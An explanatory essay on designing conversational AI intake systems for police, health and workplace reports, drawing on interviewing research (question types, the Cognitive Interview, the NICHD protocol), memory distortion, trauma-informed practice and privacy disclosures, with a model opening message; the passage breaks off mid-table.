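# How conversational AI should take accounts of abuse, symptoms and grievances that do not fit a form

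## How an account changes between the person and the record

An AI intake system is conversational software that serves as an institution's first point of contact. Someone tells it, by voice or in writing, about a theft, a pain, a manager or a violent partner. The software asks questions, then passes a record to people who may act on it. The record follows a schema, a fixed set of fields and categories such as complaint type, date, place and level of urgency. An account is what the person says happened, or what they feel, in their own words. It doesn't follow a schema, and it tends to come with gaps, doubts and details that seem to belong to another department.

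Police forces use intake systems to sort non-emergency calls. In Chatham-Kent, Ontario, callers answer a few simple questions, and the tool picks an online reporting category and sends a link to the matching form to their phone, according to 99.1 FM CKXS's *CK Police Utilizing AI For Reporting Non-Emergency Incidents* (2026). In health care, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* (July 2026) describes a triage tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. Julia Shaw, a memory researcher who co-founded the workplace chatbot Spot, told The Law Society that it helps people record memories of harassment and bullying and submit them to employers. In support services, most of the work is still at the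 design stage. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Prevention of Intimate Partner Violence* (Marcantonio, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 papers, 26 of them about building a chatbot for partner or sexual violence. Many of the designs help with disclosure (telling someone about a sensitive experience, often for the first time) and collect times, places and dates, but few of the chatbots were open to the public.

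Institutions have practical reasons to want this. The UK's non-emergency police line, 101, receives 20 million calls a year, about four million of which should go to local councils, the health service's phone line or other bodies, according to the government announcement *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026). An AI call taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, CBS News reported in *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. At that volume, someone has to be able to compare reports without reading each one in full. A clinic needs comparable fields to decide whom to see first. An employer can search for earlier complaints about a manager only if it filed them under searchable terms.

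Institutions need comparable fields before they can act, but those fields can change what people say. This lasting conflict causes most of the design problems in AI intake. An institution that kept only free narrative would struggle to notice patterns or spot urgent cases, while one that collected only fields would get tidy records that did not quite match what people had said.

### A message that no single category fits

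Take an invented message, which an employee might type into an intake system:

> "My supervisor keeps changing my shifts since I said no to driving home with him. It's not really harassment, I suppose. I haven't been sleeping, and my chest goes tight when I see his car. I think it started in March, maybe before."

Suppose the schema offers "harassment", "scheduling dispute" and "health concern".

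There is some reason to call this "harassment". The employee's shifts began to change after they turned the supervisor down, and an investigator would want to look into that sequence. But the employee has said, if weakly, that harassment is the wrong word, and the message leaves out what the supervisor said, how often, and in what spirit. The boundary is also vague in professional practice. Chambers' *HR Internal Investigations 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes a sliding scale from bad management through bullying to harassment. Filing the message as harassment settles a question that the employee left open.

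The label "scheduling dispute" describes the shifts accurately but leaves out why the person mentioned them. It may also send the complaint to the person who draws up the rota, in this case the supervisor.

"Health concern" covers the lost sleep and the tight chest. The link to the car suggests fear or anxiety, but the four-sentence account doesn't rule out a heart problem. A workplace form with no field for symptoms therefore risks giving the case less urgency than it needs (under-triage). A purely medical record leaves out the supervisor.

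Ticking all three boxes is better than ticking one, but it records only the topics and loses the connections between them. The employee's account depends on those connections, which are in the phrases "since I said no" and "when I see his car".

An account like this can change in four places: in the question that draws it out, in the person's memory, in the choice of category, and in the written record.

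### The question

Researchers who study investigative interviewing, the questioning of witnesses, victims and suspects, sort questions by how much freedom they give the person answering. Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, describe five types of question for interviews with children. The table gives one of their examples of each type, beside a question that an intake system might ask the employee.

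| Question type | Definition | Example from Sun and colleagues | Example for the supervisor message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | A request for free narrative | "Tell me everything that happened" | "Tell me more about what has been happening." |
| Cued invitation | An open request built on a detail the person has already given | "You mentioned [detail]. Tell me more about that" | "You said your shifts keep changing. Tell me more about that." |
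| Directive question | A who, what, when or where question about something already mentioned | "When did that happen?" | "When did you say no to driving home with him?" |
| Option-posing question | A question answered by yes, no or a choice from a list | "Was it day or night?" | "Is this about harassment, scheduling or your health?" |
| Suggestive question | A question that supplies a detail the person has not given, or implies the wanted answer | "He hit you, didn't he?" | "How long has he been harassing you?" |

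They advise interviewers to rely on the two kinds of invitation, use directive questions when invitations don't bring out something necessary, limit option-posing questions and avoid suggestive ones. Invitations draw the longest and most accurate answers, while option-posing questions draw short ones and encourage people to guess or simply agree with the interviewer. Experiments on question types, including their own, support much of this ranking, with some complications.

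A question's type depends on what the person has already said as well as on its wording, so the types overlap more than they appear to in a table. Sun and colleagues list "Did he hit you?" as option-posing, but it is also suggestive if the child being asked has said nothing about hitting, because it supplies a new detail. "On what date did the harassment occur?" is a directive question for someone who has reported harassment. It is suggestive for the employee above, because it treats harassment as a settled fact when they had backed away from that word.

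A fixed form puts the same wording to everyone, so it will be neutral for some people and leading for others. A drop-down menu of complaint types is an option-posing question, whatever its designer intended. If it appears on the first screen, the person has to interpret the events before describing them. A schema can most plainly alter an account when someone turns its fields into questions, because people answer the questions they are given.

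### The person's memory

A leading question can produce a wrong answer without changing the memory behind it. It can also change the memory itself, and then better questions later may not undo the change. In a 2026 article for The Conversation, the forensic psychologists Milne and May describe memory as a process of reconstruction that can be distorted by what a person encounters after the event. They rank the misinformation effect, in which inaccurate later information changes what a witness recalls, among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, and they warn that a chatbot's replies can be a source of such information.

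Delay also makes accounts less complete. *Protecting victim and witness statement* (Minhas, Elphick and Shaw, 2021) cites an experiment in which people questioned three weeks after a simulated incident recalled about 43 per cent fewer details than people questioned immediately. This is a point in favour of AI intake, because a chatbot is available at midnight on the day something happens, when a trained interviewer almost never is.

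Real cases seldom have a recording that would show whether a memory has changed. Researchers therefore use mock-event studies, in which people witness a staged or filmed event and the researchers check their accounts against it. Sun and colleagues showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of a man and a child interacting in a room. For some of the children, ChatGPT then composed questions that an assistant read aloud, and university students questioned the rest. The researchers had listed the details of each video beforehand. To explain their scoring, they describe a scene with a single white cup on a table. A child who reports a white cup is correct, one who reports a black cup is incorrect, and one who adds a phone has confabulated, because there was no phone.

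Studies of adults use the same design. Minhas and colleagues showed 127 people a film, under two minutes long, in which a man presses a woman at work for a date and hints that her promotion depends on it. Each viewer then used one of four digital tools to report what they had seen. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, adults gave a first account ten minutes after the event and had a full interview in person a week later.

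The method makes the facts certain but loses some realism. Participants watch something happen to somebody else, and nothing in their own lives depends on the report. A two-minute film shows a single scene, whereas the supervisor message covers months of small events that matter mostly as a pattern. A film also could not establish whether the employee's chest goes tight.

### The category

A person or a program decides what kind of report this is, and the timing of that decision matters. The Chatham-Kent tool picks the category first, and the category determines which form the caller receives, so the caller may not be asked about anything the form has no space for. If the category were chosen after the full account was recorded, it could still be wrong, but someone could use the account to correct it.

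The British 101 system also sorts calls early, but with more checks on the decision. An AI model matches the caller's words to a set of likely reasons for calling. According to *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, callers hear the system's interpretation and must accept or reject it. Broad categories trigger extra safeguarding questions, and if there is any doubt, the call goes straight to the police.

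These are sensible precautions against sending an emergency to the council, but they may do less for someone who doubts that their experience counts. If asked, "You are calling about a problem with your shifts. Is that right?", the employee could honestly answer yes. Forced categories can misclassify an account, but they also fail when the person agrees to a label that is partly true and there is no place to record the rest.

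### The written record

The last change happens when the account is written down, and it was happening long before AI. Milne, Nunan and colleagues (2022), in *From Verbal Account to Written Evidence*, compared transcripts of 15 interviews with witnesses and victims against the statements that the interviewing officers then wrote. The statements omitted some details, distorted others and included information that the interviewee had never mentioned. Every interviewee had signed the statement as accurate. The sample is small and the researchers call the work exploratory, but *When law enforcement interview witnesses and write their statements*, a further study of 30 interviews by serving investigators, also found inaccuracies in both the interviewing and the writing-up, and more of them where the interviewer was less skilled. The linguist Kate Haworth, who studies police interviews with suspects,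 contrasts the strict rules for preserving physical evidence with the way interview evidence changes as it moves between speech and writing.

Four distortions cover most of what can go wrong at this stage. Each is easy to produce from the supervisor message.

- Omission leaves out something the person said. "Employee reports frequent shift changes and poor sleep" has lost the refused drive home and the tight chest.
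- Addition puts in something the person did not say. "Supervisor repeatedly pressed employee to accept lifts" sounds plausible, but the message contains neither the repetition nor the pressing.
- Substitution replaces the person's word with the institution's. "Employee suffers from anxiety" stands in for "my chest goes tight when I see his car", and a bodily sensation with a known trigger has become something close to a diagnosis.
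- Loss of hedges removes the words that mark uncertainty, such as "I think" or "maybe". "Began in March" replaces "I think it started in March, maybe before."

Lost hedges can do serious damage, although they look like the most harmless of these. If the record gives March as a fact and the rota later shows that the changes began in February, the employee looks unreliable, even though the original message allowed for that possibility. Without its hedges, "It's not really harassment, I suppose" becomes "Employee states that this is not harassment", and a busy reader could close the case because of it.

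A person's words can also be replaced, and their hedges lost, before the institution receives anything. In *Stay Neutral with AI-Drafted Workplace Allegations*, the workplace investigator Reddick (2026) describes a tightly organised complaint, full of legal terms and strikingly confident conclusions. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot to make a complaint sound proper may get a document like that, and the investigator then has to work out what the person would have said unaided.

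Milne and May use the term faithfulness errors for output from record-writing software that does not accurately reflect the information given to the system. They list these separately from factual errors, and a record can contain one kind without the other. If the supervisor did press the employee again and again, a record containing that detail would be true but unfaithful, because the employee never said it. A record can also faithfully preserve a mistaken memory. A mock-event study can test whether an account is true, while comparing a record with the transcript tests only whether the record is faithful. If a suggestive question led the employee to say "he has been harassing me since March", a record that repeats those words will pass the comparison because they are in the transcript.

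## Starting the conversation: safety, choice and honest terms

People have to decide whether to use an intake system before they answer its first question. They may be typing on a phone that a partner checks, or on a laptop that belongs to the employer they want to complain about, and they don't yet know who will read what they write. Trauma-informed interviewing aims to question people who may have lived through violence or another overwhelming event without adding to the harm. There are good reasons for this aim. Many advocates also expect the approach to produce fuller accounts, but researchers have hardly tested that.

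### Six principles in a text chat

Much of the field starts from 2014 guidance from SAMHSA, the US government's agency for mental health and substance abuse services. It defines trauma partly by the person's own experience, so two people can go through the same event and only one be traumatised. It therefore recommends "universal precautions", meaning services should expect that anyone who uses them may have a history of trauma. This suits software because a few typed lines may not show who needs careful treatment.

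SAMHSA sets out six principles, which it says are not a prescribed set of practices. It wrote them for clinics and agencies, which have buildings and staff, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of how the principles apply to chat.

| Principle | What SAMHSA means by it | What it could mean in a text chat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | People feel physically and psychologically safe, by their own definition of safety | A button that leaves the page at once, and a warning that someone else may be able to see the device |
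| Trustworthiness and transparency | The organisation is open about how it works and decides | A plain statement of who reads the account and what they may do with it |
| Peer support | People who have lived through trauma help one another | Contact details for a survivors' group; software that never claims an experience of its own |
| Collaboration and mutuality | Staff share power and decisions with the people they serve | The person chooses where to begin and can correct the record |
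| Empowerment, voice and choice | The organisation builds on people's strengths and supports their choices | The options to skip, pause or stop at every question, without giving a reason |
| Cultural, historical and gender issues | The organisation moves past stereotypes and responds to people's backgrounds | A choice of language, no guesses about gender, and somewhere to report other than the police |

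*Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of these ideas for interviews. The Cognitive Interview is a method that Fisher and the psychologist Edward Geiselman devised in the 1980s to help witnesses remember. The witness does most of the talking, mentally returns to the scene and reports everything that comes to mind. In the adapted version, the interviewer first explains what will happen, asks whether the person still wants to go ahead, and lets them decide the pace and the breaks. When asking for a first account, the interviewer says "Begin where you want and end where you want" and adds that the order is not important.

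Some questions, such as what the person was wearing, can sound like accusations. Fisher and colleagues advise explaining beforehand why the answer matters to the investigation and that the question implies neither doubt nor blame. They also avoid "why" questions. To learn why someone stayed in the car, an interviewer asks what, if anything, the person was thinking or feeling at that moment.

Most of this applies to a text chat too, and some of it may work better there. A person can put the phone down for an hour without keeping anyone waiting. But an interviewer in the room can see when someone starts to shake and suggest a break, whereas the software can detect only that the typing has stopped, so the pause option has to stay on the screen throughout. If the session expires after ten minutes of silence, the person loses the control over pace that the opening message offered.

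The traditional Cognitive Interview tells witnesses not to guess. Fisher and colleagues drop that instruction because victims may hold back anything they are unsure of. They instead ask victims to include uncertain details and say which ones they are unsure about. This could well bring in more errors along with more information. The trade is reasonable if the record preserves the victim's uncertainty, but a schema with no place for it would make guesses look like facts.

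### What researchers have tested

The Cognitive Interview has strong support. Fisher and colleagues count 120 to 140 laboratory experiments, in which it almost always drew out considerably more information than the comparison interview, at about the same accuracy. In a field study in Miami, robbery detectives trained in it obtained 50 to 60 per cent more information than untrained colleagues. In Israel, 60 victims and witnesses of terrorist attacks were each interviewed a second time. Those given a Cognitive Interview added 42 new details on average, while those given another standard interview added 12. Fisher helped invent the method, but independent reviewers also rate it highly. Department of Justice Canada's *Interview techniques* calls it the gold standard, but notes that research on its use with traumatic events is still sparse.

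The trauma-informed additions have far less evidence behind them. Fisher and colleagues report a survey of 62 investigators in Quebec who had trained in their version. The investigators said they were getting more relevant information and had a better relationship with the people they interviewed. Nobody compared the accounts themselves, and Fisher and colleagues say the method needs more objective measures.

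*Comparison of Forensic Interview Techniques* (Stackle, Wright and DePrince, 2021) is a rare direct test of trauma-informed interviewing. Forty-five students watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute film of an attempted armed robbery, shot from a camera on the victim's helmet. Half an hour later, each student had either an enhanced Cognitive Interview or a trauma-informed one. The trauma-informed interviewer acknowledged that remembering a crime can be hard, asked what the student was "able to remember", and asked about sensations, feelings and the most difficult part. The two groups did not differ significantly in accurate details, inaccurate details or satisfaction with the interview. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, and the film is unlikely to have traumatised many of them. The result is mildly reassuring about accuracy, but the study did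 not test whether the approach helps traumatised people.

Reviews of police practice don't fill the gap. *Practices for Law Enforcement Interviews of Potential Human Trafficking Victims* (Hoogesteyn and Taniguchi, 2024) surveyed the literature for the US National Institute of Justice. According to a 2025 summary by the COPS Office, the community policing arm of the US Department of Justice, little is known about how well interviewing strategies work with trafficking victims. *Responding to Sexual Assault* (McQueen and Murphy-Oikonen), a review of police training, found 12 studies in 10 papers. The studies measured outcomes for the police, and an officer who has learned more about sexual assault does not necessarily obtain a better account.

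The evidence about warmth is firmer, although it comes from children. *Effects of Interviewer Support on Children's Memory and Suggestibility* (2019), a meta-analysis of 15 experiments, addressed the worry that kindness makes children say what adults want to hear. It found that supportive interviewers improved the accuracy of children's reports when the support was "noncontingent", meaning that it did not depend on what the child said. For a chatbot, the safest reading is that it should stay equally warm whatever the answer, because praise or sympathy for particular answers can alter what people recall.

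People are entitled to stop the conversation and to get an explanation before a painful question, so an institution can offer both without a trial showing that they improve accuracy. But it shouldn't advertise them as ways to get more accurate reports.

### The dispute over fragmented memory

The advice not to demand chronological order often comes with a theory that trauma fragments memory. The best-known method built on that theory is the Forensic Experiential Trauma Interview (FETI), which Russell Strand developed while working in US Army military police training. In a course description published by the Wisconsin Department of Health Services, he describes traumatic memories as fragmented sensations and emotions that lack narrative and sequence. The interviewer first acknowledges the victim's trauma, then asks about sights, sounds, smells and feelings. Strand says the method produces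 better evidence and that drastically fewer victims take back their reports. More than 700 military agents and prosecutors had trained in it since 2009, according to *New Approach Helps Sexual Assault Victims Recall Details*, a 2014 US Defense Department article.

The US Air Force rejected the method. Its report to Congress, quoted at length on the blog *Forensic Experiential Trauma Interview* (2017), called the method "loosely constructed" and "based on flawed science", and said that replacing the Cognitive Interview with it would be irresponsible. Department of Justice Canada's *Adult forensic interviewing techniques* says that no published study has validated the protocol, and that claims for it rest largely on anecdotes and testimonials. The psychologist Richard McNally, quoted in the law review article *Trauma and Memory*, argues that extreme stress strengthens memory for the central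 parts of an overwhelming experience, which is nearly the opposite of Strand's view.

In defense of FETI, Lori Heitman, a former army investigator who directs programming at the company that teaches it, told Stelter, the editor of a public safety website, that police learn to question suspects and then use the same techniques on victims. That may be a good reason to train police differently, but it is not evidence for FETI in particular.

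Fisher and colleagues offer a more substantial reply, though they defend the research on stress rather than FETI. In their account, every memory of an event is incomplete and fragmentary. Severe stress widens the gap between central details, which people store well, and peripheral ones, which they store poorly. It also tends to strengthen memory for the beginning of an assault and weaken it for later parts. Stress during the interview can block recall even of central details. They add that a detail is central if the victim paid attention to it, regardless of what an investigator might expect. One woman stared at a light across the room while a man raped her, and she could recall only a menacing look in his eyes from his face.

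McNally and Fisher's group disagree less about this than the quarrel over FETI suggests, since both hold that stress favours memory for central details. The stronger claim, that trauma leaves memories in a special fragmented form which sensory questions can unlock, is poorly supported. People still disagree about whether interviewers should learn the neurobiology at all. Critics cited by Department of Justice Canada fear that it will lead interviewers to expect the same reactions from every victim. Fisher and colleagues answer that interviewers without this knowledge disbelieve people whose memory gaps look odd. Nearly all of their Quebec trainees said the lessons helped them understand interviewees, which is encouraging but can't show that they understood them correctly.

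An intake system does not need to settle any of this. People who remember events in order will usually tell them that way, and those who don't can start in the middle without losing anything. The system should not treat gaps as a sign of lying or trauma. The employee in the supervisor message wrote "I think it started in March, maybe before", which is how people ordinarily talk about dates, so a chatbot that answered with a remark about trauma and memory would have introduced a diagnosis.

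There is less reason to copy the sensory questions into a first contact. They often require people to describe troubling experiences in detail, and about a third of the Quebec investigators found that part of the interview somewhat difficult to carry out, even though they had trained for it and were in the room. Someone typing alone at night has no trained interviewer with them, and the institution seldom needs details such as smells to decide who should read the report.

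### How much to ask

For *What Survivors of Sexual Violence Want When Disclosing Their Experiences* (2025), Mayer, Peterson and colleagues interviewed 51 people about the reactions they had wanted, or would want, when they told someone about sexual violence in person or online. Online, they found judgement and probing for details unsupportive. In person, probing also made them feel invalidated. They wanted acknowledgement, support for whatever they chose to do next and, often, to hear "It's not your fault". One woman recalled that when a friend told her that what had happened was technically rape, she "just wasn't ready to accept that yet".

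The online part of the study concerned posts in the #MeToo movement, where the questions came from other social media users who had no need for the answers. Some participants were describing hypothetical disclosures, and Mayer and colleagues did not separate these from real ones. The finding suggests that people may hear a follow-up question as doubt or curiosity unless they know what it is for. It doesn't mean that an intake system should never ask one, since an employer or a clinic does need some details.

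A sensible rule is to ask for a detail at first contact only if someone will act on the answer soon. In the supervisor case, the system should ask about the tight chest, because the answer helps show how quickly the person needs help. It should also find out who normally handles complaints in that department, because the report must not go to the supervisor. The exact words of any refusal in the car park could wait for a caseworker.

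Waiting risks losing details, though, because people forget them within weeks. The system can let the person choose whether to write down more now, while it is fresh, or leave it for the caseworker. If they choose to go on, the prompts should leave room for an empty answer. Fisher and colleagues use the phrase "what if any" so that having nothing to add doesn't feel like a failure. They also tell people at the end that they may remember more later and can get in touch if they do.

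An intake system can't provide some of what survivors asked for. In online disclosures, they welcomed replies from people who had been through something similar. A chatbot has no such experience, and if it implied otherwise it would be lying to someone at a difficult time. It also can't say whose fault something was before anyone has looked into it. It can acknowledge that writing was hard and make sure the person knows how to reach someone who could say more.

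### Whether people tell a machine more

One common argument for AI intake is that people will tell a machine things they would hide from a human. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) cite work from 2014 by Lucas and colleagues, among others, for the idea that people can disclose to a chatbot without fear of judgement. For their own study, they generated 10,000 short synthetic dialogues about post-traumatic stress and asked 116 people to rate how empathetic various models' replies were. These ratings don't show whether people would disclose more to a chatbot, because a reply can seem empathetic without getting anyone to reveal more.

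Some evidence suggests that people will use such tools. Henry, Witt and Vasil (2024), in *A 'design justice' approach to developing digital tools for addressing gender-based violence*, review research in which some victims preferred digital tools because they seemed more private and easier to reach than in-person services. Their chatbot, Umibot, gives Australians information about the abuse of intimate images, and had held over 3,380 conversations with more than 2,600 users when they wrote. Those figures show demand, but they can't show that the same people would have said less to a counsellor. Henry and colleagues call for more research on whether such chatbots work.

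Socially anxious people may not prefer a machine, though one might expect them to. Tomas and Immerzeel (2025), in *Chatbots in eyewitness interviews*, surveyed 183 Dutch citizens about whether they would use a chatbot to give a witness account. People were more willing if they thought it would be useful and easy to use. Ease of use counted for less among people with higher social anxiety, who were also less likely to adopt the chatbot. Trust in the police did not change how strongly usefulness or ease of use was linked to willingness. The survey measured intentions, so it can't show what anyone would have disclosed, but it is a reason not to make a chatbot the only way for shy or frightened people to give an account.

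Even if people disclose much more to an AI in private chats, they might not do so at intake. The argument for this effect depends on people feeling that nobody is judging them, but an intake system passes their account to someone who will. A designer could probably get more disclosure by letting people forget that someone will read what they say, but that would be a kind of deception, and it would harm the person who confided.

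### What the person needs to know first

People can misjudge who will read what they tell a chatbot. In *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, Wilkins (2026) describes a Florida case from October 2026 in which a woman allegedly wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about a plan to attack a sheriff's office. The company's monitoring software flagged the chats, an employee read them, and the company informed the police, who arrested her. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a "diary". She apparently did not know that employees could read her chats.

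Few people would want a company to keep a threat like that to itself. Wilkins compares the case to the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, where OpenAI staff had known about the shooter's ChatGPT logs months earlier. An operator that might have to decide whether to report a threat can't honestly promise complete confidentiality. But a blank text box that replies politely feels private, and someone reporting abuse is just as likely to treat it as a diary. They may also write something like "I could kill him", and they should know beforehand who might see it.

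The opening therefore has to specify who will read the account. "Our team" is too vague. The employee with the changing shifts needs to know whether the supervisor can open the report, and whether the supervisor will find out about it if an investigation begins. If the institution rents its software, the supplier's staff may read the account too.

It also has to name the events that lead to a report outside the institution. A sentence such as "we may share information where the law requires it" leaves the person to guess what the law requires. They need to know whether a mention of a child at risk, a weapon or suicidal thoughts will bring in someone else, who that would be, and whether anyone will ask them first. These events depend on local law and the institution's duties, so each operator has to supply its own list.

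The system should also tell people how long it will keep what they tell it. Henry and colleagues designed Umibot to store no personal information or conversations, and to explain this in plain language. An intake system has to keep a record, so it has to say how long it keeps reports and how long it keeps unsent drafts. It should also cover what happens if the service closes or another company buys it, because a promise to delete accounts is worth little if it lapses then. Henry and colleagues list at least four chatbots for victims of abuse or harassment that have shut down, including Hello Cass in Australia and rAInbow in South Africa, and suspect that cost was often the reason.

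Terms like these will put some people off, including some who need help. But a person who stops at the opening message can still go elsewhere, a choice they lose once their report has reached someone they didn't expect.

### A model opening message

This message is for an imagined employer. A real employer would have to change any factual promise that was not true of its own system. On a phone, the message should run over two screens, with the first four items on the first screen, because people need those before they type anything.

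> This is an automated system. You can use it to report something that has happened at work, or something that is worrying you. If someone else can see this device, you may want to use another one. "Leave now" closes this page but does not clear your browsing history. When you press Send, two caseworkers in Employee Relations will read your report. Your manager cannot open it. If the caseworkers investigate, they may have to tell the people involved what the report is about, but they will talk to you first. However, if you write that someone is in immediate danger, the system alerts the caseworker on duty before you press Send, and the caseworker may call the emergency services without asking you. We keep reports for six years and delete unsent drafts after seven days. Our software supplier's staff cannot read them. These rules will still apply if we change supplier. You can skip any question,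 take a break or stop, and you don't have to say why. If you would rather talk to a person, you can call the number at the top of this page. You can start wherever you like, and you don't need to put things in order or know what to call them. If you are unsure about something, you can include it and say so. Some people find this hard to write about, and you can take as long as you need. Would you like to start?

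"This is an automated system" makes clear that the person is talking to a machine, and there is no name or friendly "I" to suggest otherwise. The words "something that is worrying you" are meant for people like the employee who thought that what had happened wasn't really harassment. A page headed "Report harassment" might have turned that person away.

The device warning follows Umibot, which has a quick exit button on its main page but puts its advice on monitored devices in a separate resources section. Here the advice comes first, because someone whose partner reads their phone needs it before they write anything the partner could find. The remark about browsing history is needed because a button marked "Leave now" could easily give a false sense of safety.

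The phrase "Two caseworkers in Employee Relations" makes clear who will read the report. The sentence about the manager addresses what is likely to be the first worry of anyone complaining about a manager. The message also needs to make clear that an investigation can seldom be kept secret from the person under investigation, because a reporter who learned that later would have reason to feel tricked. It should include "They will talk to you first" only if the caseworkers always do so.

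Because there is a Send button, people reasonably assume that a draft is private. If the software scans for emergencies while they type, that assumption is wrong, and the message has to tell them about this exception for danger. How the system should recognise and respond to an emergency is a separate problem.

The periods of six years and seven days are only examples, but it is important to include both and to make the second long enough for someone to take a real break and come back. An employer whose supplier does review conversations would have to say so in place of the current sentence about the supplier.

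Software can follow Fisher and colleagues' advice on pace by letting people skip questions, pause or stop. "You don't have to say why" matters because asking for a reason would give people who refuse a question another one to answer. The telephone number is for people who don't want to confide in a chatbot, such as some of the socially anxious people in Tomas and Immerzeel's survey.

"Start wherever you like" and the words about order come from the adapted Cognitive Interview, and they help whichever side is right in the debate about trauma and memory. The phrase "know what to call them" is included with a woman from Mayer and colleagues' study in mind, whose friend used the word rape before she was ready for it. The invitation to include uncertain details replaces the old instruction not to guess, so whoever writes the record must show which details the person was unsure of.

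The closest the message comes to sympathy is the sentence "Some people find this hard to write about." A FETI interviewer would begin by acknowledging the victim's trauma, but Department of Justice Canada reports the objection that this presumes an assault before the person has described anything. The sentence in the message implies nothing about what happened, and because everyone sees it, nobody receives it as a reward for a particular kind of answer.

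The last line asks for consent, as Fisher and colleagues do at the same point. They find that interviewees are often surprised by the question because they assumed they had to submit to the interview, and that their attitude shifts noticeably once they say yes. This observation comes from practice, and nobody seems to have measured it. The question is only worth asking if the system acts on a "No" by closing the chat, leaving the telephone number on the screen and not asking again.

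## Asking for the account without leading it

Once the person agrees to start, the system should ask its broadest question first and narrow down only as far as it has to. The best-tested version of this order is the NICHD protocol, a script for interviewing children who may have been abused. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) wrote it because training alone had not worked. In *A structured forensic interview protocol improves the quality and informativeness*, Lamb, Orbach and colleagues (2007) describe interviewers in six countries who seldom asked open questions. Even those with extensive training, who knew the advice and often believed they were following it, strayed from it. Language models stray from this advice in much the same way.

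### From the widest question to the narrowest

The AI should begin with an open invitation, such as "Tell me what has been happening." To answer it, people have to search their own memories. When a question lists options, they only have to recognise one, and the options come from the questioner. Lamb and colleagues report that in real investigations the answer to a single free-recall prompt is three to five times as informative as the answer to a more focused one. At intake, a narrower opening would also be a guess, because nobody yet knows what the report is about.

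Before this point in the NICHD protocol, the interviewer explains that the child can say "I don't know" or correct the interviewer, then has the child practise by describing a recent neutral event in detail. An adult who has come to complain about a supervisor would probably find a question about their weekend bizarre, so a chatbot can just say how much detail is useful. It is still worth telling people of any age that they can correct the chatbot.

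After the invitation, the interviewer should stay quiet or say little more than "OK" or "go on". People find this very hard. Minhas and colleagues cite work in which interviewers interrupted after an average of between two and ten seconds. In text chat, many people send a story as a string of short messages, and software that answers the first one interrupts them. It should wait until the typing has stopped for some time, and then send only "Go on, if there is more."

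Voice systems have to tell a pause from the end of an answer. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice model interview 15 students about their use of AI tools. It did not reliably distinguish pauses from finished answers, and several students felt interrupted. A slow interviewer may even help. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the assistant who typed children's answers into ChatGPT took almost nine seconds to return with a question, compared with three and a half for the human interviewers. Sun and colleagues suggest that the delay gave the children time to remember. They did not test this, but waiting a few seconds adds little to the length of an interview.

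Cued invitations come next. Lamb and colleagues put them ahead of directive questions because they add no information and let the person choose what kind of detail to give. They still steer the account a little, because whoever is asking has to pick the cue. If the system picked "harassment" from the employee's "It's not really harassment, I suppose", the conversation would turn to the label. Taking cues in the order the person raised them is a reasonable default.

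The protocol makes an early exception for one forced-choice question. As soon as the first narrative ends, the interviewer asks whether this happened "one time or more than one time". The answer lets the interviewer ask about each incident separately. The employee has already said that the supervisor "keeps" changing their shifts, so the system can skip that question and say, "Tell me about the last time it happened."

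Directive questions come next, for details that someone still needs. They limit the answer to a category the interviewer chooses. A person asked "When was that?" gives a date, and may well then wait for the next question instead of going on with the story.

Option-posing questions come last because they bring in matters that the person hasn't raised. A wrong suggestion can affect everything the person says afterwards, so it does least harm near the end. The system should ask an option-posing question only if a decision depends on the answer, because putting these questions last doesn't by itself make them rare. Even in interviews that followed the protocol, option-posing and suggestive questions together produced about a quarter of the details.

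### How strong the evidence is

There is good field evidence that the protocol improves how interviewers question children. In studies from four countries, interviewers who used it asked at least three times as many open questions, and about half as many option-posing and suggestive ones, as interviewers who did not use it in comparable cases with children of the same age. Even preschool children made more than 80 per cent of their first disclosures of sexual abuse in answer to free-recall prompts.

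It is harder to establish whether the accounts were more accurate, because investigators seldom know what happened. The argument that they were rests mainly on laboratory studies, in which open questions drew more accurate answers, and on a few field studies that could check accuracy. *Do Best Practice Interviews with Child Abuse Victims Influence Case Processing?* (2008) followed cases after the interview. Prosecutors were significantly more likely to file charges after protocol interviews than in cases from before the protocol, most clearly when the child was seven to nine. That is encouraging, but other things may have changed between the two periods, and a charge doesn't prove that an account was accurate.

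For adults, the better evidence comes from the Cognitive Interview. *The cognitive interview*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with nearly 2,500 interviewees, found that the method raised the number of correct details by 0.87 standard deviations compared with a control interview, a large effect, and the number of incorrect details by 0.28. The share of details that were correct was similar, at 85 per cent with the Cognitive Interview and 82 per cent with the control. A later review with the same title, by Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010), found the same pattern and no difference in the rate at which people invented details.

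People who say more also make more mistakes, even if the proportion stays about the same. Horry and colleagues (2020), writing about a self-administered version of the Cognitive Interview, suggest that people lower their threshold for reporting what they remember. An institution that asks for everything should therefore expect some errors, and a caseworker who treats one wrong detail as a sign of dishonesty will penalise the people who tried hardest to be complete.

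These figures describe the whole Cognitive Interview, including the mental return to the scene, so they can't show how much the order of questions contributes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, questions of the recommended types each drew more correct details than other questions did (1.58 against 0.97), but also more incorrect ones (0.18 against 0.12). About a tenth of the details were wrong either way. Hardly anyone asked a truly open question, so nearly all the recommended questions were directive. We can therefore learn little from this result about invitations, but it does suggest that a plain "what" or "where" question increases the amount of detail in an answer more than its accuracy.

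### Chatbots that follow a script

Minhas and colleagues came close to testing the cued invitation by itself. Their four reporting tools all looked like a text chat on a phone. The first asked a single open question. The questionnaire added general follow-up questions that people could scroll through, and the basic chatbot asked the same questions one at a time. The fourth tool, the AI CI (for "cognitive interview"), differed from the basic chatbot only in its follow-ups. It inserted keywords from the person's answer into a set request, such as "You referred to Mike. Please tell me more about Mike." The table gives the average number of details people reported about the harassment film.

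| Tool | Correct details | Extra descriptive details | Incorrect details |
|---|---|---|---|
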